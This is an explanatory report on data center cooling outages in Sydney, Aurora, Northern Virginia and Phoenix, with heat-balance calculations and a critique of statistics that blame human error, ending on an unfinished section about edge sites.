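A chiller needs water flowing through it before its compressor starts, partly because still water could freeze inside. Its controller therefore normally signals the pump to run first. In Sydney, the pumps never received that signal from the five chillers, according to the preliminary review quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. Microsoft didn't yet know why and was investigating with the manufacturer.

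Staff had to go to the roof and restart the chillers one after another, moving from one data center to the next. The published accounts don't describe the steps at each machine, but a manual restart generally means clearing the fault at the chiller's control panel and making sure its pump is running.

Meanwhile, the servers kept heating the water. A chiller's protection prevents it from starting if the water is too hot, because warm water boils the refrigerant at a higher pressure. The compressor then has to move denser gas, which can overload its motor. In Sydney, this protection stopped the staff from restarting the five chillers they needed to cool the water.

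An energy balance shows how they got out of the trap. If the servers give off heat at a rate $P$ and $n$ running chillers can each remove heat at a rate $C$, water of mass $M$ and specific heat $c$ warms at the rate

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{P-nC}{M\,c}$$

If the halls needed four chillers that evening, their heat load was between $3C$ and $4C$, where $C$ is the capacity of one chiller. The one running chiller could remove only a quarter to a third of that heat. The water would start to cool only once the load fell below $C$, so staff had to switch off at least two-thirds of the load, and perhaps more than three-quarters. This calculation ignores the heat that the building absorbed, but it shows why a small cut would not have been enough. The chillers were running again 38 minutes after the decision to shut down the halls.

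A smaller cut in load made earlier could have given staff more time. At a load of $4C$ with one chiller running, the excess heat is $3C$. Halving the load reduces the excess to $C$, so the water takes three times as long to warm by the same amount. The preliminary review acknowledged that, with better information, staff could have sequenced the shutdowns and the transfer of work to other sites differently. Microsoft was improving its reporting of chilled-water temperatures so that staff could make these decisions sooner, according to Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023).

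Control Global's Joe Weiss also suggests that the outage could have been a cyberattack, because he considers it extremely unlikely that five pump signals would fail together by accident. He has no direct evidence of an attack. His argument would be reasonable if the failures were independent, since five chillers that each had a 1% chance of failing to restart would all fail only once in 10 billion times. But the same sag hit all of them, and a flaw shared by their controls could stop them all. Of about 20 chillers, 13 needed a manual restart, which suggests a shared weakness.

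### A race across the roof

The halls took much longer to overheat than a dense liquid-cooled hall would, perhaps because the plant held a lot of cold water or the servers were running below full load. Storage and databases began to fail 109 minutes after the sag. Staff still ran out of time to reset the chillers, and Hughes described people scrambling across a very large site while the temperature rose.

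The order in which they worked mattered as well as their speed. Suppose the team reached the roof after 60 minutes and then took 12 minutes per chiller. The $k$th chiller would be running after

$$t_k = 60 + 12k$$

minutes. The 12 minutes is an assumption, but it fits the timeline fairly well. The team would finish the eighth chiller and turn to the last five after 156 minutes, and Microsoft's timeline records the failed attempts on those five at 154 minutes.

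The two halls already had one standby chiller running, so they needed three more. The next table compares how long it takes to get those three running with different staff numbers and restart orders. It assumes that seven people work 7/3 as fast as three, and that the water stays cool enough for the chillers to start.

| Staff resetting chillers | Position of the two halls in the order | Time until they have four chillers |
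|---|---|---|
| 3 | Last | 192 minutes |
| 7 | Last | about 117 minutes |
| 3 | First | 96 minutes |
| 7 | First | about 75 minutes |

In this example, changing the order helps more than adding four people. Only the plans that start with the two halls finish before the 109-minute mark. But if the water had become too hot within the first hour, neither change would have helped unless staff had also reached the roof sooner or shut down some servers first.

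### Three people or seven

The preliminary review said the night team was too small to restart the chillers in time on such a large campus. Microsoft temporarily increased the team from three people to seven. The review also called the emergency operating procedure (EOP) "slow to execute" for a failure of that size. The use of a three-person team at a campus serving banks and an airline drew headlines. Social media users blamed Microsoft's recent layoffs, though Information Age reports no evidence that the layoffs had affected this team.

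In the final review, Microsoft said the preliminary figure of three had covered only "critical environment" staff, and it changed the published text to correct the misconception. Hughes said these three were the people available to reset the chillers. Other operations staff were on site and in the operations center. Microsoft also concluded that the existing staff would have been enough if the team had restarted the chillers with the highest heat load first.

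The correction changes the headcount but not the number of people who could restart the chillers. The staffing figure for a manual takeover should therefore count the people who can reach the equipment and are qualified to restart it.

Microsoft's claim that three people would have been enough is harder to judge, because it had an interest in blaming the order of the restarts rather than understaffing, which would look worse. But Microsoft had already said in its preliminary review that it was considering restarting the chillers with the highest load first, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*, so it did not invent this explanation later. The rough calculation above also supports the claim, provided the water was still cool enough when the team arrived.

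iTnews argues that more staff would only have reached the same result faster, because the chillers themselves had problems. The final review suggests otherwise. It describes the hot water as the obstacle only at the last five chillers, which implies that manual restarts had worked on the other eight. If so, a larger team could have reached the last five while they would still start.

Outside experts were cautious about the staffing numbers. John Booth, a data center consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that three people is usual for a night shift, and that sites often rely on contractors who promise to respond within four hours. Under that promise, a contractor called at the time of the sag in Sydney could have arrived as late as 12:41, more than an hour after the decision to shut down the halls. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute said he couldn't tell whether three or seven people was right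 without calculating the site's needs. He had been through a similar failure, in which spare equipment didn't take over and the water quickly became too hot for the chillers to restart.

Booth also saw a basic design flaw and said the sag should have started the backup generators. That probably wouldn't have kept the chillers from tripping, because a sag can end in less than a second and generators take several seconds to start. Battery power for the chiller controls, or controls that restart properly after a sag, would address the problem more directly. Booth's call for tests that include chiller failures and recovery procedures is more convincing. The tests would need to reproduce both voltage sags and complete power cuts, because the controls may respond differently to each.

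### Manual work in the server halls

Cooling was back within limits less than five hours after the sag, but repairing the damage took days. Heat had damaged some storage hardware, and the diagnostic tools couldn't examine servers that were offline. Staff had to remove components and put them back one at a time to find the ones that prevented each server from starting. To recover all the data, they had to put some faulty parts back temporarily.

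Software slowed the recovery. One automated system approved outdated requests and marked healthy storage servers as unhealthy. A group of servers hosting more than 250,000 databases also failed. Microsoft had no well-tested tools for moving databases out of a failed group, so engineers had to use scripts and intervene manually for each move. About half of the region's clusters for Cosmos DB, another Azure database service, went down or were badly degraded, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*.

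The uneven damage also made it hard for Microsoft to tell customers whether they were affected. Ozar points out that customers who hadn't paid for copies of their databases in another data center were responsible for their own recovery. Customers had little time to prepare. *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023) is a log kept by Global-Roam, which supplies software for Australia's electricity market. It records the first effects on the company's systems at about 10:40 UTC. Global-Roam passed on Microsoft's explanation of a cooling problem at 11:19, 15 minutes before the decision to shut down the halls. The electricity market's operator, AEMO, declared a major incident. Most of Global-Roam's services were back by 22:24 UTC, and Microsoft reports that the vast majority of Azure services had recovered by 22:40. Microsoft finished restoring the rest on September 3.

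### Putting the restart back into software

Microsoft changed the EOP so that staff restart the chillers with the highest heat load first. It also updated the chiller management system to prevent the restart failure. The four extra technicians were there to restart chillers manually until that update was ready.

Hughes argued that the chillers should have restarted without anyone going to the roof, and that it is better to let software fix a problem than to send people. He is right about this failure, because working software can start several chillers within minutes, before three people could reach them.

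But staff still need to be able to restart the plant manually. In an earlier outage at Azure's UK South region, several chilled-water pumps shut down, and engineers put the cooling system into manual mode and reset the pumps, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cooling loss causes outage Microsoft Azure's UK South region*. That data center was unavailable for nearly 11 hours. The better the automatic restart works, the less often staff will restart the plant manually outside drills. And if Microsoft reduces the night team again once the software is fixed, fewer people will be there to do it the next time the software fails.

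## Cooling failures in Aurora, Northern Virginia and Phoenix, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, cooling failed at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, that houses the computers of CME Group, one of the world's largest exchanges for derivatives (contracts, such as futures, whose value depends on the price of something else). The site belongs to CyrusOne, which rents space to other companies. CME's markets shut down more than 16 hours after the first warning to customers and stayed down for more than ten hours. There was more time to respond than in Sydney, where staff ran out of time to restart the chillers, but the first repair attempts made the problem worse.

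Two more cooling failures followed in 2026, at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in Northern Virginia and at a RadiusDC site in Phoenix. In their accounts, the companies don't mention AI control of the cooling at any of the three sites.

### A winter changeover in Aurora

A cooling tower sprays warm condenser water over a stack of thin sheets while a fan pulls air through, and the cooled water collects in a basin underneath. In winter, water left in an idle tower can freeze and damage it, so staff drain the towers they don't need. On November 26, staff and contractors in Aurora switched the towers to a different operating mode for the cold weather. They didn't follow protocol, according to a confidential report cited in Bloomberg's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage* (2025), which Carrier Management reprinted. CyrusOne said in a statement, reported in Energy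 Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), that they failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the towers before a freeze, and that this overloaded the cooling system.

Neither account explains whether they drained too many towers, worked in the wrong order or left water behind that froze. Any of these could have left the towers unable to release enough heat, since freezing air can't cool the warm water unless the water reaches it. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reported temperatures above 100 °F (38 °C) inside the building despite the frigid weather.

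The likely chain from the towers to the server halls starts with the heat that the towers have to reject:

$$Q_{\text{towers}} = P + W$$

Here $P$ is the servers' heat and $W$ is the electricity the chillers use, which also ends up as heat in the condenser water. When the towers can't keep up, this water gets warmer and the chillers need more electricity to push heat into it. If the servers produce 10 megawatts and the chillers use 1.7, the towers have to reject 11.7 megawatts. A 50% rise in the chillers' consumption would raise that to about 12.6, at a time when the towers can reject less than usual. If the water keeps warming, the pressure inside the chillers rises until their built-in protection shuts them down. The chilled water then warms up, and the halls warm up after it.

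This can take minutes or many hours. If the condenser loop in the example holds 200 cubic meters of water and the towers lose a quarter of their capacity, the surplus heat of about 2.9 megawatts would warm the loop by roughly 13 °C in an hour, all else being equal. But the towers that still work remove more heat as the water warms, so the temperature may level off before the chillers trip, leaving a plant that looks stable but has almost no margin.

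Spare chillers wouldn't have solved a shortage of tower capacity, because they would have put their heat into the same condenser water. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* lists condenser water among the shared systems that can defeat an N+1 design.

### Sixteen hours of trouble

CyrusOne first told its clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time on Thanksgiving Day, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME emailed its announcement of the halt at 8:41 that evening. The 12 hours in the headline apparently run only to the start of evening trading.

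CME said the data center's first attempts at a fix "further exacerbated the problem" and eventually led several chillers to fail. The companies haven't disclosed what those attempts were. If the towers were the bottleneck, starting more chillers, an obvious response to a warming hall, would have done little good and might have added heat to the condenser loop. Staff had to trace the fault to an outdoor change made the day before, possibly by another shift.

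Later, CyrusOne sent in its top engineers and its chief executive, Eric Schwartz. The company restarted several chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. The site never lost power, so staff didn't also have to deal with an electrical fault, as staff in Sydney did.

It is unclear how well the people on site knew the plant. CyrusOne had outsourced operations at roughly 50 North American data centers to the property company Jones Lang LaSalle. Bloomberg reports that the outsourcing divided CyrusOne's executives, some of whom wanted all sites to work the same way while others feared that service would get worse. Some prospective tenants went elsewhere, partly because they wanted more of the operator's own employees on hand in an emergency. But other data center companies outsource too, and Bloomberg doesn't establish that Jones Lang LaSalle's workers made the mistake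 or that CyrusOne's own would have avoided it.

### CME's decision to stay

CME had a backup data center near New York but decided not to move there because it expected a short outage based on the information it had. Bloomberg describes the recovery plan as complex, and CME had no way to keep trading going seamlessly during a move. A move would have disrupted both CME's systems and those of trading firms, which had spent years competing for positions close to the Aurora site to save fractions of a second.

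Staying was reasonable if the outage was going to be brief. The difficulty is that a repair can seem nearly finished for hours, and CME kept telling clients to expect a fix in the "near term." A time limit agreed in advance would help. If a move takes $S$ hours, CME could wait $S$ hours for the repair and then start moving. With $R$ as the time the repair actually takes, the outage lasts

$$\begin{cases} R & \text{if } R \le S \\ 2S & \text{if } R > S \end{cases}$$

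This is never more than twice the smaller of $R$ and $S$, which is the best result possible with perfect foresight. Assuming a move took three hours, CME would have resumed trading after six hours under this rule. Futures and options actually reopened at 7:30 the next morning (Chepkova, 2025, *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’*), 10 hours and 49 minutes after the email. The rule accounts only for time, though, and a rushed move might have lost orders or created new faults. CME could have reduced that risk by preparing in the hours after CyrusOne's first warning.

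In its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), CME Group blames human error for the cooling failure and calls the effect on its business limited and not material. After the failure, Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne. Citigroup analysts noted that data center leases can let tenants leave over cooling failures, although they expected this failure to be a one-off.

### Would automation have prevented it?

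Bloomberg reports that the roughly twenty-year-old facility ran on outdated architecture and "didn't automate critical functions." Industry executives told Bloomberg that the outage showed the danger of running a data center without basic automatic temperature controls and systems that can override human mistakes.

The argument is fairly strong for this mistake. A control system can check a planned changeover against a simple rule that no tower may be taken out of service unless the remaining ones can reject $P + W$ with some margin. It could also warn staff when a basin's water level falls or the condenser water gets unusually warm. None of this needs machine learning. But if staff drain a tower by opening a valve by hand, software can only raise an alarm, so preventing the mistake would also take motorized valves or a physical lock.

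The outage is much weaker evidence for automation in general. Bloomberg doesn't specify which functions staff ran by hand, and the executives judged the site after it had failed. Nobody has published the number of winter changeovers that staff complete by hand without trouble, or the number that automatic systems get wrong. Automatic systems also fail, as in Sydney, where five chillers didn't restart automatically as they were supposed to.

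Most of the remedies CyrusOne has listed publicly concern its staff and how they work. It updated its cold-weather procedures, increased the number of engineers on site and expanded training. It is also strengthening the plant in phases, and has installed more redundancy in the cooling systems, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In January 2026, CyrusOne appointed a new executive, Robert Johnson, to oversee its US operations, according to Data Center Frontier's *CyrusOne Hones AI-Era Data Center Strategy for Power, Pace, and Reliability* (2026).

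The case for AI control is weaker still, because a supervisory controller like Google's chooses setpoints and doesn't drain cooling towers. It might even have masked the fault for a while by running the remaining fans faster.

Aurora also suggests that deskilling through automation is not the only reason staff may be unprepared for an emergency. The site had little automation, but a winter changeover happens only about once a year, so staff get little practice at it even when they do it by hand.

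### Northern Virginia: waiting for cooling

On May 7, 2026, servers lost power in one of AWS's Availability Zones in Northern Virginia. A zone is one or more data centers that AWS designs to operate independently of the region's other zones. The table is based on AWS's updates, which IsDown's *Outage in Philips HealthSuite Digital Platform* (2026) reproduces.

| Pacific time | Hours after the start | Event |
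|---|---|---|
| 4:20 p.m. | 0 | Servers begin to fail |
| 5:25 p.m. | 1.1 | AWS posts its first notice |
| 5:53 p.m. | 1.6 | AWS reports high temperatures in a single data center |
| 6:47 p.m. | 2.5 | AWS has moved traffic for most services out of the zone |
| 8:06 p.m. | 3.8 | AWS reports slower progress on cooling than it expected |
| 9:12 p.m. | 4.9 | Some of the equipment has power again |
| 10:11 p.m. | 5.9 | AWS reports extra cooling capacity and some recovered racks |
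| 1:32 a.m. | 9.2 | The rest of the cooling is taking longer than planned, and AWS gives no finishing time |
| 3:54 a.m. | 11.6 | AWS expects full recovery to take several more hours |

AWS attributes the failures to a "loss of power during a thermal event," but doesn't say whether protective equipment or people cut the power. *The Chiller Doesn't Get a Security Budget* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor SecuriThings, describes automatic shutdowns. The alert to AWS's engineers was automatic, and they were at work within minutes.

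Moving traffic took less than two and a half hours, but restoring the cooling took far longer. AWS could bring servers back only as fast as it restored cooling, because a hall with half its cooling can safely run only about half its normal load, and less while the building is still hot. AWS advised customers who needed to recover sooner to start replacement servers in another zone from saved copies of their data.

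Many customers had no such replacement ready. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had problems for about seven hours, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. CME also had trouble with one of its trading platforms that day, but CNA's *Amazon reports cloud outage at North Virginia data center* reported no confirmed connection to the outage.

Reports differ on when the outage ended. SecuriThings says it lasted roughly twelve hours, but AWS still expected several more hours of work at that point. Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures* puts the end at 11:30 on Friday morning, without giving a time zone, and mentions timeouts more than an hour later. An 11:30 end would mean the outage lasted about 16 hours if the time is Eastern, or 19 if it is Pacific.

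AWS's updates never give a reason for the cooling shortfall. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* suggested faulty equipment, outdoor conditions and the dense AI servers AWS had been adding to the region as possible causes, but had no evidence for any of them. Coinbase was waiting for an official AWS retrospective. In August, SecuriThings still described the outage only as a cooling failure. Without knowing the cause, nobody outside AWS can judge whether better automation or more people on site would have prevented the outage.

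### Phoenix: two disturbances in 25 minutes

At 11:06 p.m. on August 12, 2026, staff at RadiusDC's Phoenix data center noticed signs of trouble on the power grid and immediately called in more people, according to the incident report in *RadiusDC PHXDC01 Cooling Outage* (2026) from 1GServers, a hosting company that rents space there. At 11:31 p.m., a second disturbance hit the same electrical systems and interrupted power to one chiller after another.

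A conventional chiller takes 10 to 15 minutes to restart, so any that had tripped at 11:06 would have been running again only briefly, or would still have been starting. Extra staff couldn't have changed much in 25 minutes, and 1GServers doesn't report whether any had arrived by then.

The loss of some chillers can also overload the rest. If five identical chillers each run at 70% of capacity, the total load is 350% of what one chiller can handle. The table shows the load on each chiller as others stop:

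| Chillers running | Load on each |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 3 | 117% |

With three left, the plant can't carry the load, and the chilled water warms even though all three are running at full capacity. In Phoenix, a cooling tower also needed new bearings. RadiusDC had planned that work for the next afternoon and tried to move it up when the trouble began. RadiusDC says the maintenance made the failure worse, but doesn't say whether the tower was out of service at the time.

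The heat then spread to the electrical rooms, where it disrupted the breakers that supply customers' racks. Breakers often trip at a lower current when they are hot, so a cooling failure can cause a power failure. Customers also had trouble reaching the support ticketing system.

The repeated power interruptions had damaged some of the chillers' parts, so restarting the chillers wasn't enough. RadiusDC repaired the chillers and used a crane to bring in a temporary one with its own generator. It also set up portable coolers and fans in the server halls and electrical rooms, and restored power in stages once temperatures had fallen. As in Sydney, battery-backed chiller controls might have prevented some of the trips, and equipment that disconnects the chillers until the grid has settled might have prevented some of the damage.

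RadiusDC doesn't say when it fully recovered. One of its tenants, the web hosting company Namecheap, restored its last services at 3:50 a.m. Eastern time on August 15, according to SecuriThings. That was about 49 hours after the second disturbance. SecuriThings says recovery took roughly fifteen hours from the storm that it blames for the outage. This doesn't fit RadiusDC's times, but the figure may cover only the time Namecheap's services were offline.

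Power and cooling also failed together in July 2026 at a Google data center in the Netherlands, part of the company's europe-west4 cloud region. SecuriThings, citing Data Center Dynamics, attributes the failure to an electrical grid fault that forced an emergency shutdown of nearly fifteen hours. This account is secondhand, so the duration in particular is uncertain.

### Comparing the failures

| | Aurora | Northern Virginia | Phoenix |
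|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff and contractors didn't follow the procedure for draining the towers | Not disclosed | Two grid disturbances |
| What was automatic | Little is known, but staff ran some critical functions by hand | The alert to engineers, and reportedly the server shutdowns | Not described |
| What people did | Made the problem worse at first, then restarted chillers and added temporary cooling | Moved traffic, restored cooling and restarted racks gradually | Repaired chillers, brought in a temporary one and restored power in stages |
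| Time to recovery | 10 hours 49 minutes, until futures reopened | Probably 16 to 19 hours | About 49 hours, for one tenant |

The recovery times are not directly comparable because Aurora's is how long futures trading was halted, while Phoenix's depends on how quickly one tenant restored its services. None of the operators has published when its cooling fully returned to normal.

Only one of the three failures is publicly known to have started with human error, but all three recoveries needed people to restore equipment or bring in more. AI software might have helped staff in Aurora find the fault sooner if it had access to the right sensors and had learned to recognize a botched changeover.

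Software can reduce the heat from servers more easily than it can repair a chiller. AWS protected many services by moving work elsewhere while its engineers dealt with the cooling, whereas CME had to choose between waiting and a difficult move. CoreWeave, which uses Phaidra's AI agent on its liquid-cooled racks, had a cooling problem in one of its zones on November 20, 2026. outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026) reports that the company powered down some servers to reduce heat while it investigated. The notice gives no cause and doesn't mention the agent.

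## How much human error contributes to outages

The Aurora failure fits a claim that people in the data center industry have repeated for years, that human error causes about 70% of outages. Handing more of the work to software would not necessarily prevent most outages, because the surveys behind such figures measure only how often people played some part in a failure, without assessing whether software would have done better.

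### Where the 70% comes from

The Uptime Institute has collected confidential incident reports from large data centers since 1994. It attributed over 73% of the events in just under 5,000 reports to human factors, according to Network Computing's *Automation Not The Solution For Human Error*. Only about 500 of those reports described a complete shutdown. Most incidents in the database are not outages, and many are near misses, in which something went wrong but the computers kept running.

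The claim became stronger as others repeated it. CNet Training's *New research finds 70% of data center outages directly attributable to human* (2016) takes its headline from a Schneider Electric white paper that cites Uptime's database. Gupta (2024), in *Datacenter Disasters*, a set of university lecture slides, lists human error as the leading cause at 70%, ahead of power outages, overheating and fire. These categories overlap, since human error can cause a power outage, as when a technician opens the wrong breaker.

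Other counts give very different results. CNet Training's *Human Errors* (2017) cites a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that attributed 22% of outages to accidental human error, slightly less than the share caused by failures of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the servers' battery backup. CNet Training points out that the 22% leaves out earlier mistakes that may have caused some of the equipment failures.

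*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) classifies human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause because it is so hard to separate from other causes. For example, if a UPS fails after botched maintenance, operators usually record a power problem. Uptime Institute also asks whether a software error made at the factory should count as human error, and notes that the real cause may be poor training, fatigue or equipment that is needlessly difficult to operate.

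| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| Over 73% | Incidents reported to Uptime, many of them near misses |
| 22% | Outages that Ponemon attributed to accidental human error in 2016 |
| Nearly 40% | Organizations that had a major outage caused by human error within three years, as cited by BRG |
| Two-thirds to four-fifths | Major outages with some element of human error, in Uptime's historical data |
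| 92% | Respondents in 2026 who said human error had contributed to their significant outages |

### What Uptime asked in its latest surveys

In Uptime's 2025 annual survey, 96 respondents named the primary cause of their latest impactful outage. Power accounted for 45% and cooling for 14%. Human error was not among the categories, but Uptime asked about it in a separate survey in February and March 2026. Of 220 respondents, 31% called human error a minor contributor to their significant, serious or severe outages, 30% a moderate one and 31% a major one. In total, 92% said it contributed, but only 61% called its contribution moderate or major.

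The same outage can appear in both sets of figures. Donnellan and colleagues list Aurora as a cooling failure, and their description of it begins with a procedural error.

They also describe the 92% as referring to each respondent's most recent outage, and elsewhere as nine out of ten outages. But the question covered any such outages over the past three years, so the figure is a share of respondents. If each outage has a probability $p$ of involving human error, and an organization has had $n$ of them, the chance that at least one involved human error is

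$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 60% and three outages, this is 94%. So the 92% is compatible with a much lower rate per outage and doesn't show that human error has become more common than Uptime's older estimates suggested.

Another question, answered by 199 people, asked how human error had most commonly contributed. 59% chose failure to follow procedures, followed by incorrect processes or procedures (36%), installation problems (25%), in-service problems (25%) and insufficient staff (23%). Respondents could choose up to three answers, so these categories overlap. A manager answering the survey might report a failure to follow procedures when a technician skipped a step because the written procedure was out of date or the shift was too small to carry it out in time.

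In the 2025 annual survey, 87% of 98 respondents said that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented their outage. The share was 80% in 2024 and 89% in 2026, according to Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*. This category is broader than human error, since better management could mean paying for more maintenance. The respondents were also judging in hindsight, and people who know how a failure happened can nearly always find a decision that would have prevented it. A fairer test would compare the days before outages with ordinary days. If staff also skip steps on most days when nothing goes wrong, a skipped step before an outage is weaker evidence that it contributed to the outage.

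The small samples add more uncertainty. For a random sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin of error on a share $p$ is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error for the 45% who named power is 10 percentage points either way. A year later, 56% of 85 respondents named power, a rise that chance alone could explain. The 14% who named cooling were about 13 people. The true uncertainty is larger, because these weren't random samples. People chose to take the surveys and could skip questions. Uptime Institute's *2026 Resiliency Survey* (2026) had 1,035 respondents, roughly half of them from vendors, but the 92% is based on only 220 answers. Managers who blame their staff may have been more or less willing to answer than those embarrassed by their own mistakes.

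Uptime also sells training and reviews of how data centers are managed, so it benefits if operators believe that better management prevents outages. The belief may still be correct, but nobody outside Uptime can check the confidential incident reports.

### What automation could prevent

The case for automation is strongest for preventing missed steps. Software carries out a sequence in the same order every time, and it can keep a pump from starting until a sensor confirms that the valve is open. Since 59% of respondents named failure to follow procedures, preventing even half of those failures would be a large gain. Software can also act on many machines at once, which the three people resetting chillers in Sydney couldn't do.

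The long-term trend is consistent with this. The share of operators who reported an outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 47% in 2026. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that automatic failover and traffic rerouting may partly explain why more organizations now report no IT outages. But operators also opened newer sites, upgraded equipment and improved their procedures during those years, so the trend doesn't show how much automation contributed.

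When Uptime asked 382 operators what had done most to improve resilience over the past three years, 36% chose automation and controls, fewer than the 47% who chose training and staffing or the 47% who chose better procedures. Even so, 42% of those asked about 2026 planned to spend more on automation. They may expect it to work better than it has so far, or they may be struggling to hire. In the July survey, 53% had difficulty finding qualified candidates.

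The benefit also depends on which tasks the software takes over. A conventional interlock may help more with mistakes like the one in Aurora than an AI that only chooses setpoints. Many operators are wary of giving AI control. Only 31% of respondents in the July survey would let AI adjust equipment setpoints within fixed ranges, and 16% would let it make configuration changes to mechanical and electrical equipment. The share who saw a lower risk of human error as a benefit of AI fell from 51% in 2025 to 40%.

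### Why 92% of outages would not disappear

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and organizations, object that the argument for automation attributes outages to single causes. Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), a blog post about running web services, discusses the safety researcher Richard Cook's claim that it is "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to one root cause. The damage in the Sydney outage required a voltage sag, chiller controls that didn't restart and a slow manual recovery. When outages have several causes, human error and design flaws could each contribute to 90% of them, so the shares don't have to add up to 100%.

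If an outage needs several causes, removing the human mistake prevents it even if the other faults remain. This partly supports the case for automation, but the software has to remove the mistake without introducing another.

Kitchen Soap (2012) argues that labels for human performance can hide why an action made sense to the person at the time. Heslin (2018), writing for Uptime in *Solving the Issue of Complex Systems Failure*, makes the related argument that the industry blames front-line staff for management mistakes. If managers cut maintenance or write an unworkable procedure, automating the procedure may only reproduce the problem faster. The same managers will also decide how carefully to test the software.

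Automation moves some errors from shift staff to the people who design and configure the controls. A programmer who leaves out a step affects every machine that runs the code, rather than the one machine a technician's mistake would usually affect. Donnellan and colleagues see signs of this change in IT outages, because software and firmware faults have overtaken configuration problems as the most common cause. The evidence is weak, since the shares were 53% and 51% of 74 respondents, a difference of about one person.

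People also prevent outages, and surveys of outages leave out their successes. Suppose a group of data centers has $O$ outages a year. After automation, the number becomes

$$O' = O - R + A + L$$

where $R$ is the number of outages that automation prevents, $A$ is the number that its own faults cause, and $L$ is the number that staff used to prevent but no longer do. With invented figures, let $O$ be 100, with human error contributing to 92. If automation prevents 40% of those 92, $R$ is about 37. Let $A$ be 10, and suppose staff currently stop 400 faults a year from becoming outages.

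| Share of rescues lost | Lost rescues ($L$) | Outages after automation ($O'$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73 |
| 1% | 4 | 77 |
| 5% | 20 | 93 |
| 10% | 40 | 113 |

The outcome depends heavily on how often staff prevent an outage and how often they would fail to, and nobody has published either number for data centers. Uptime's near-miss reports might help, but Uptime leaves them out of its published analysis. In some of those near misses, spare equipment rather than staff would have stopped the fault.

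Automation needn't reduce the number of rescues by staff, because it can free them to do more inspections. But it can also introduce new mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how people over-rely on automated systems even when other information contradicts them. If an operator accepts a bad automated decision, a survey respondent could reasonably count the resulting outage as human error. The share of outages involving human error could therefore stay at 92% even if automation halved the total number of outages.

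### Outages that automatic controls caused

Uptime doesn't report what share of all outages automation causes. The closest figure is for power outages, where 8% of 129 respondents listed controls failure among the most common causes, and 34% listed failures of the transfer switches that move a site from the grid to its generators. These switches usually work automatically too. There is no similar breakdown for cooling.

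Outage categories can obscure the role of automation, just as they can obscure human error. AWS traced its October 2025 outage to a hidden defect in its automated DNS management. According to iTnews, two automated components interacted in an unlikely way and left an empty record that the automation failed to repair. But Donnellan and colleagues list the cause as a "networking system/configuration error." Companies and their critics may also disagree about the cause of an outage. PC Gamer reports that the Financial Times's sources blamed a 13-hour AWS interruption on an AI coding tool, while Amazon blamed access permissions.

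Software incidents provide more direct data. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched a collection of more than 10,000 incident reports for terms such as "automated" and "load balancing," and narrowed the results to 189 incidents that involved automation. People had to intervene in 75% of them. This figure probably overstates how often automation requires human intervention, because a fault that software fixes within seconds rarely leads to a written report. Automation also did not cause all 189 incidents, since in some it only detected the problem or helped to solve it.

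The evidence on cooling consists of individual cases. Besides the chillers in Sydney, the clearest is an AWS failure in Tokyo on August 23, 2019. A bug in third-party cooling control software caused excessive communication between the control system and the plant's devices, which knocked the control system offline, according to The Stack. The local fallback was supposed to run the cooling at maximum until the control system returned, but in one data center the cooling shut down instead. Staff could see little of the plant's condition while the control system was down and had to reset equipment by hand, according to Tech Monitor. The bug, the failed fallback and the missing information all came from automation.

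Automatic safety systems can also keep staff from reaching failed equipment. When air handlers failed at an AWS data center in Frankfurt, a safety system prevented staff from entering to fix them, according to Data Center Dynamics. AWS said its operators could normally have solved the problem before it affected customers. After another outage, in Northern Virginia, AWS planned to put more engineers on site around the clock so they could complete the switch to generators by hand before the batteries ran out.

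## Unstaffed edge sites and remote operations centers

Posting engineers around the clock, as AWS planned to do in Northern Virginia, makes sense for a very large building but is much harder to justify at an edge site. Edge sites are small data centers placed near their users so that data travels a shorter distance. O'Reilly's *Operating the Edge Data Center* describes the usual edge site as a metal box on a concrete pad, near a cell tower or industrial building, that is almost always unoccupied.

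A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a site at all times takes more than four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave. Twenty sites would need about 100 people, most of whom would have little to do on most shifts. DCD's *The robotic Edge* points out that large data centers always have some staff available, which made fully autonomous equipment a low priority. Relying on people to attend many small sites may become unsustainable.

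Companies have planned far more of these sites than they are running. TelecomTV's *Italy's FiberCop plots 100 edge datacentres* (2026) reports that FiberCop, an Italian network company, plans to put more than 100 in telephone exchanges and had opened one, in Rome. Available Infrastructure (2026) announced in March that it would have 1,000 sites across the US by the end of the year, and said the first were already live. Keeping one person at each of them at all hours would require about 5,000 employees.

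### How EdgeConneX runs sites from a distance

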